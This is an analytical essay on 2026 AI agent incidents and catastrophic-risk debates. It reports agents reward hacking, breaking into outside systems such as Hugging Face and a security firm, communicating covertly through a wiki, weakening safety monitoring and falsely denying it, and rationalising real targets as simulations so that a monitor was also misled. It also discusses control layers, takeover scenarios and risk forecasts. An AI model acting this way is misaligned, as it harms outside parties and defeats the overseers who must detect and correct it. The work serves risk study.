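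The agents did little harm compared with what they might have done. They obtained some private data and many of Hugging Face's internal credentials, but OpenAI says its own customers' data wasn't affected. Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

### Would a careful developer have had the same failure?

OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour partly to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developer didn't intend. Researchers have known about reward hacking for at least a decade. During one of the training runs that produced the main model, complicated forms of cheating became more common, and the training rewarded them. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. A careful company using the same training methods would probably have built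 a model with similar behaviour.

OpenAI might well have caught the agents sooner, though. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise how serious this was. The company approved the restart two days after it opened a security investigation. It ran these tests without the protections it uses for customers, which can make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It also wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

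The incident is good evidence that a leading company was careless, but much weaker evidence that the race caused the carelessness. Haste could plausibly explain the quick restart and the missing monitors, but neither report lists competition as a cause, and the independent investigators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards. Large organisations often fail to pass on warnings even when they have no rivals.

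The model behind most of the attack was for internal research only, so the attack also doesn't fit the usual picture of competition pushing a company to release a dangerous system too soon.

The number of agents matters too. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one does is about 86 per cent, and the others then only have to find the board. As companies run more agents at once, behaviour that looks too rare to worry about in a test of one agent becomes likely.

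### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found nothing else as serious. All four happened in security exercises that the same outside partner had built. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

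| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept insisting that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
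| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Decided it was using a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic hasn't studied this incident in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic thought these were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept saying that the internet was simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the surrounding context, were much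 more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also found recklessness, but no coordination between agents, no attempt at concealment, and no goal beyond the assigned task. The misalignment was therefore narrower than in the attack on Hugging Face. The damage was also limited, although it may have been serious for the company whose records Claude deleted.

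A more careful developer would probably have avoided these incidents, because testing the internet connection would have revealed the error. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. It has published nothing to suggest that the error came from hurrying to beat a rival.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no products, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. So a tester outside the race had a similar problem with the same model, although a company in the race had trained it.

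### Other cases, and what companies disclose

From mid-May, OpenAI's agents also used a German-language coding wiki as a message board, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company knew about this for weeks without telling the public. After outside researchers published the evidence, OpenAI said the case had seemed similar to ones it had already shared (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). The damage was mainly to a volunteer project, and the behaviour was the same unauthorised communication as in July. A company worried about its reputation has a reason to keep such incidents quiet, and rivalry strengthens that reason.

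OpenAI has since become more transparent. By mid-October, Fortune reported, it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

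Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October may matter more than any of these. ABC News reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The immediate harm was a gap in the monitoring that the company relies on to discover other misbehaviour. An agent could misread an instruction even at a very careful company, but the false denial is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

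METR's catalogue of earlier cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, was more reassuring on this point. It listed 25 incidents in which agents both overstepped their authority and acted deceptively, but no agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

### Early warnings or contained errors?

Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos thinks the Hugging Face break-in was more about containment than about a new kind of attacker. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's first three incidents, which is that ordinary security practices still determine the outcome. On this view, companies connected powerful tools to networks they hadn't secured, then found the errors, published them and fixed them.

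There is some good evidence that misbehaviour doesn't have to grow with capability if developers work on it. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, that model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning has also become less common across the company's released models.

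OpenAI, however, calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". METR had already studied the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in the first half of the year that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge (summarised in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). OpenAI itself had launched the agents behind the July attack, so it was not quite a rogue deployment, but it was close enough to make METR's assessment look sound.

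The two readings are largely compatible. A company can correct each error while later errors become more dangerous. If new models misbehave 30 per cent of the time instead of 80, but companies run ten times as many agents in risky situations, the number of incidents still rises almost fourfold. Each incident may also do more harm, since a more capable agent can gain access to more systems.

The record of finding errors is too weak to support the view that these incidents were contained errors. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for seven months, and outsiders exposed the German wiki. Anthropic also found in a test that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor too. There may also be incidents that nobody has found.

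### What today's systems can't show about superintelligence

These incidents show that current training can produce systems that knowingly break rules to finish a task, but not that a superintelligence would want to take over. The agents were trying to score well on tests, and nobody saw them pursue a plan that extended beyond the test. Better training might stop the rule-breaking, or it might teach a system to satisfy its evaluators while keeping other aims.

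Observing more incidents may not settle this. Investigators learned what the agents were doing largely by reading their reasoning, which is already an incomplete record. If a future system could hide its aims perfectly, it would leave the same clean record as an aligned one, so the record couldn't show which it was. Simulated tests have a similar weakness. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings weren't real.

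Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive question is what happens when nobody can intervene. Hugging Face could lock the agents out, and OpenAI could stop the tests. No incident so far has involved a system that people could not shut down.

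## Whether a failure would reach the whole of civilisation: expert analyses and forecasts

If an AI system escaped human control, the damage would depend on its ability to harm eight billion people spread across every continent. Researchers can study that ability without knowing whether an AI would ever aim to harm anyone, as a small team at RAND tried to do in 2025.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

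Michael Vermeer, a scientist who worked with an engineer and a mathematician, explains their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count a disaster that left survivors, even if it ended civilisation.

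They looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change, and found nuclear war the easiest to rule out. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone, because people are too numerous and scattered. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout couldn't cover all the usable farmland.

Disease was harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, but that communities that saw the danger would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them some other way. The team couldn't tell whether disease was a likely extinction risk and couldn't exclude it, according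 to passages of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, because some people could move towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and an amount smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team accepted that this might disprove its hypothesis, though it wasn't clear what AI would contribute.

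Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control of the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Today's systems are probably furthest from the last of these. An AI that killed most people would also kill the workers who run its power stations, and the RAND team expects that its infrastructure would then almost certainly shut down. A robot economy like the one in AI 2027 would remove that obstacle.

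An AI race could meet some of these requirements. Armies that fear falling behind may connect AI to their weapons, and two rival powers may each build millions of robots. Rivalry would have less effect on whether an AI aimed at extinction, although hurried training could make unwanted goals more likely.

Vermeer says none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of the three threats they studied, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a superintelligence would cause extinction as a side effect of using the world's resources for something else.

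The analysis is much less reassuring about collapse. A war that used every nuclear weapon would leave survivors, but it would be a civilisational collapse by almost any definition. The team adds that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so a collapse could lead to extinction later. However, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that survivors could recover without rebuilding today's institutions or technologies, as long as they kept or restored enough capacity for a viable future.

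### Control takes fewer deaths than extinction

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, says RAND asked the wrong question, because conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. The same proportion of today's world population would be about a million people. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted, including causing human extinction.

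The Dutch example is a good reason to think that disempowerment needs far less killing than extinction, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could take control. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy their cities, and an AI would need robots or obedient people to do the same. The German occupation ended after five years because stronger countries fought on, but no such countries would be left if an AI took over everywhere.

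One commenter complained that the Observatory's reply moved the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. The complaint is fair, but that limit also means RAND's conclusion can't reassure anyone whose main worry is losing control of AI.

### Whether defenders would keep up

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, expects people to fight back rather than mostly hide, as RAND's survivors do. He objects that in AI 2027's race ending, the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are, even though the same story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in everyone's buildings.

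For disease, Buterin suggests that better air could cut transmission fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would lower that to about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. But his range for the combined cut is 10 to 20, and at 10 measles would still spread. An attacker who released a disease in many cities at once would also depend less on people infecting each other, so the defence would need the sensors he describes to detect an unknown virus early.

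He is similarly optimistic about hacking in the long run, because developers could use excellent bug-finding AI to remove flaws before releasing their software. To counter manipulation, he wants people to have AI loyal to them on their own devices. He doesn't expect these defences to succeed completely, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

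Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that in AI 2027's race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the defenders would have to get their tools from misaligned systems. Those systems could produce many impressive defences but omit the ones that would stop a takeover.

In the same discussion, Tom Davidson thought a company could catch this by asking human experts to list promising defences. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the omission would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would ever agree it was suspicious, since companies neglect worthwhile projects all the time for innocent reasons.

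Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier while AI was rapidly improving itself. The leading companies have been about that close in 2026. But at least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expected alignment to delay a company by more than three months, which is hard to accept in a race. Davidson was less worried about a delay of that size, because building large physical defences would take years, and so would a takeover.

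Having several superintelligences might not help if none was aligned. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, warned that they might cooperate and divide the gains among themselves.

Kokotajlo conceded that the real ending would probably be less tidy than the one in AI 2027, and could be more like "a messy war". If so, Buterin's defences might lead to civilisational collapse instead of extinction, which would be better but still terrible.

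### AI as an ordinary technology

Buterin accepts most of the AI 2027 story for the sake of argument, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they argue that AI will spread slowly through society, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of how they use it.

They agree that companies often race to the bottom on safety. This happened with steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation, and in each case regulation helped to end the race by making companies pay for the harm they caused. In their modern example, self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think social media went worse partly because it is hard to prove that a product caused a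 particular harm.

These examples make a strong case that races are often fixable. But they come from industries in which accidents were visible and society survived them, so people could improve safety afterwards, as they did after steamboat explosions. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company could be big enough to "take down civilization with it", but they see this mainly as a reason to prevent such concentration of power.

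They see no obvious reason for countries to race each other to the bottom on safety, because accidents mostly hurt the country where they happen. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but not to build unsafe nuclear power stations. However, their analysis excludes military AI, and with it the route to collapse through war, so their optimism about national rivalry applies only to civilian uses.

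Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid called YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until more measurements settled the question. They think further research could similarly show that the danger of misalignment is really zero. They also expect an AI to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone lets it make consequential decisions.

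The July break-in at Hugging Face counts against this last claim, because nobody had decided to trust those agents with another company's systems. But the damage was limited and ordinary security work ended the attack, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the best defences lie outside the model.

Their later writing has mostly defended the same position. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* called it odd that people had come round to their view because one model, GPT-5, was disappointing. People should be equally wary of changing sides because of a single break-in. In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* answered a critic who agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far but wanted governments to restrict the release of dangerous models. Narayanan and Kapoor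 prefer resilience, meaning preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents, though they admit governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress faces strict speed limits, and that humans can control AI without aligning it. The evidence from 2026 favours the AI Futures Project on speed limits, since AI has clearly sped up AI research. The evidence on how slowly AI will spread is less clear, because a company can automate its own laboratory long before hospitals and power companies change how they work, and most of the damage a civilisation could suffer would happen in places like those.

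*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects may be unlike anything before, even if they arrive gradually at first. The paper accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about policy, because slowing down would weaken defences while adversaries improved their attacks, and it argues that the West should keep control of the technology. So even someone who rejects the "normal technology" view can favour racing.

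### Four layers that would all have to fail

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne turn the problem round in *AI Survival Stories*. They ask how humanity might survive the next few thousand years with AI, and find four main ways:

1. **Technical plateau:** AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard.
2. **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it that powerful.
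3. **Alignment:** very powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
4. **Oversight:** some powerful AI does have such goals, but people reliably detect it and switch it off.

They borrow the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident gets through only where the holes line up. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is

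0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6 per cent. With 90 per cent for each layer it is one in 10,000, and with 10 per cent it is 66 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues think the most optimistic figures are unreasonable and that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on how many layers someone thinks of. Buterin's defences could be a fifth layer, and if they also had a 50 per cent chance of working, the risk would fall to about 3 per cent. But Cappelen and colleagues count a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction, and air filters wouldn't prevent that.

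A race could weaken several layers together. Rivals find it harder to agree on a ban, and each may spend less time on alignment and less money on oversight. Suppose the technical layer always has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and there is an even chance of a race. With a race, each of the other three layers fails 80 per cent of the time. Without one, each fails 20 per cent of the time. Every layer still fails half the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is now

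- with a race: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 25.6 per cent
- without a race: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 per cent.

The average of the two is 13 per cent, about twice the original figure. Someone who estimated each layer separately and multiplied the results would underestimate the risk by about half. These numbers are invented, but the mistake is easy to make whenever one cause affects several safeguards.

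Alignment techniques can also fail together inside a single company. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether the techniques that developers combine would fail independently or together. Three techniques that each fail 1 per cent of the time would all fail once in a million cases if their failures were independent, but once in a hundred if the same flaw defeated all three. The Mythos 5 incident is a real example of a shared failure, because the model's mistake also misled the monitor that Anthropic tested on it.

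Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the likelier ways to bring about a ban, provided that AI clearly caused the accident and nobody can blame an easily corrected mistake. Safety work that prevents a medium-sized disaster could therefore remove the warning that would have stopped a much larger one. The incidents of 2026 led to short pauses and calls for pacing, but companies could trace several of the incidents to configuration errors or missing monitors, which made a ban seem less necessary.

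### How far today's systems are from that kind of damage

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be relevant to biological weapons. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial can't exclude a modest benefit.

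Completing those tasks would still leave a novice very far from having a weapon, let alone one that could end civilisation. But the trial used models from mid-2025, which are now old. Anthropic already treats a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, as capable enough to need safeguards against helping with known chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026 it judged that its stronger Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new chemical or biological weapons. The trial also tested how AI helps beginners, whereas an AI acting on its own could look for experts to persuade or pay.

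The cyber results are more alarming. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. They had no human help, and the network had no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Eight months earlier, a model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time.

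At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost less than $2 million. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Breaking into one company is also very different from cutting off a country's electricity, which engineers can often restore by hand. To cause a collapse, attackers would have to disable essential systems across much of the world and prevent repairs until shortages and disorder became hard to reverse. The test shows that an AI can take one of the early steps cheaply, but it did not cover the later ones.

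According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The report predates that summer's incidents, in which agents showed some early signs of hiding their actions and evading oversight.

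### Surveys and forecasts

Nobody has observed a civilisational failure of this kind, so researchers have also asked people how likely they think it is. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They ran the survey for the research group AI Impacts, and about 15 per cent of those they invited replied.

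*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events over a few months or years. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them.

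In spring 2023 some of the same researchers gathered 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

| Question | Who answered | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
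| Will human inability to control AI cause the same outcomes? | AI researchers, 2023 | 10% |
| Will AI kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, before 2100? | AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% |
| Will AI cause extinction by 2100, leaving fewer than 5,000 people? | AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
| Will AI cause extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100? | Worried group, 2023 | 20% |
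| | Sceptical group, 2023 | 0.12% |

The first two rows show how unstable such answers are. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. It is twice as high, probably because different researchers answered each question and the second question made them think of a particular danger. The mean answer to the first question was 16 per cent, far above the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

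In the tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI is a quarter of their median for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. For the superforecasters, the fraction is a little under a fifth. Dividing one median by another gives only an approximation, but the two groups seem to agree roughly on how likely an AI catastrophe of that size would be to go on to kill nearly everyone. They disagree much more about whether one will happen at all.

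Collapse gets little separate attention. The last question in the table includes it only in an extreme form, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for a million years. A collapse that survivors recovered from wouldn't count, and neither would most cases of disempowerment. The question about the death of a tenth of humanity is the closest to collapse as defined here, though 800 million people could die without the world's institutions collapsing.

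None of these questions compares the risk with a race to the risk without one, so the answers are not estimates of how much risk a race adds. The AI Impacts survey came closest by asking researchers which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace than the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Many evidently don't think slowing down would improve the future.

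Some well-known individuals give higher figures than the typical researcher. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction within the next decade was over 10 per cent, and that the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) also reports estimates of 10 to 20 per cent from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20 per cent from Musk and 25 per cent from Amodei. Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which is broader than extinction. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks human disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not.

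Hubinger's estimate is also higher relative to the others when expressed as a yearly risk. A steady risk of 10 per cent a decade is about 1 per cent a year. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 0.005 per cent a year, roughly 200 times lower.

### Why they disagree so much

Some of the difference comes from who is answering. People who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to go into AI safety, which partly explains a high average among safety researchers. Working at an AI company might push estimates either way, since employees have seen more of the systems but also have money and reputations at stake.

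Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened before. That usually works well, but human extinction has no earlier cases, and the method has done badly on AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, superforecasters in 2022 gave an average chance of about 2 per cent that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to distrust forecasts that relied on slow progress. Their extinction forecasts weren't necessarily as wrong, because an AI can be very good at mathematics without being able or inclined to kill people. The institute found that people who did better on the short-term questions weren't noticeably more or less worried about the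 long-term ones.

Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement about risk. In the 2023 exercise, both the worried and the sceptical group thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI much more capable than today's would exist by 2100. The sceptics expected the change to take longer and people to adapt as it happened. When the researchers asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the gap between the groups' forecasts mostly closed, with medians of 40 per cent in the worried group and 30 per cent in the sceptical one.

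Narayanan and Kapoor's guide describes this kind of dispute as a clash of worldviews, each of which seems obviously true to the people who hold it. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's forecast had fallen only from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The two groups also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would bring their forecasts closer together. The best one they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.
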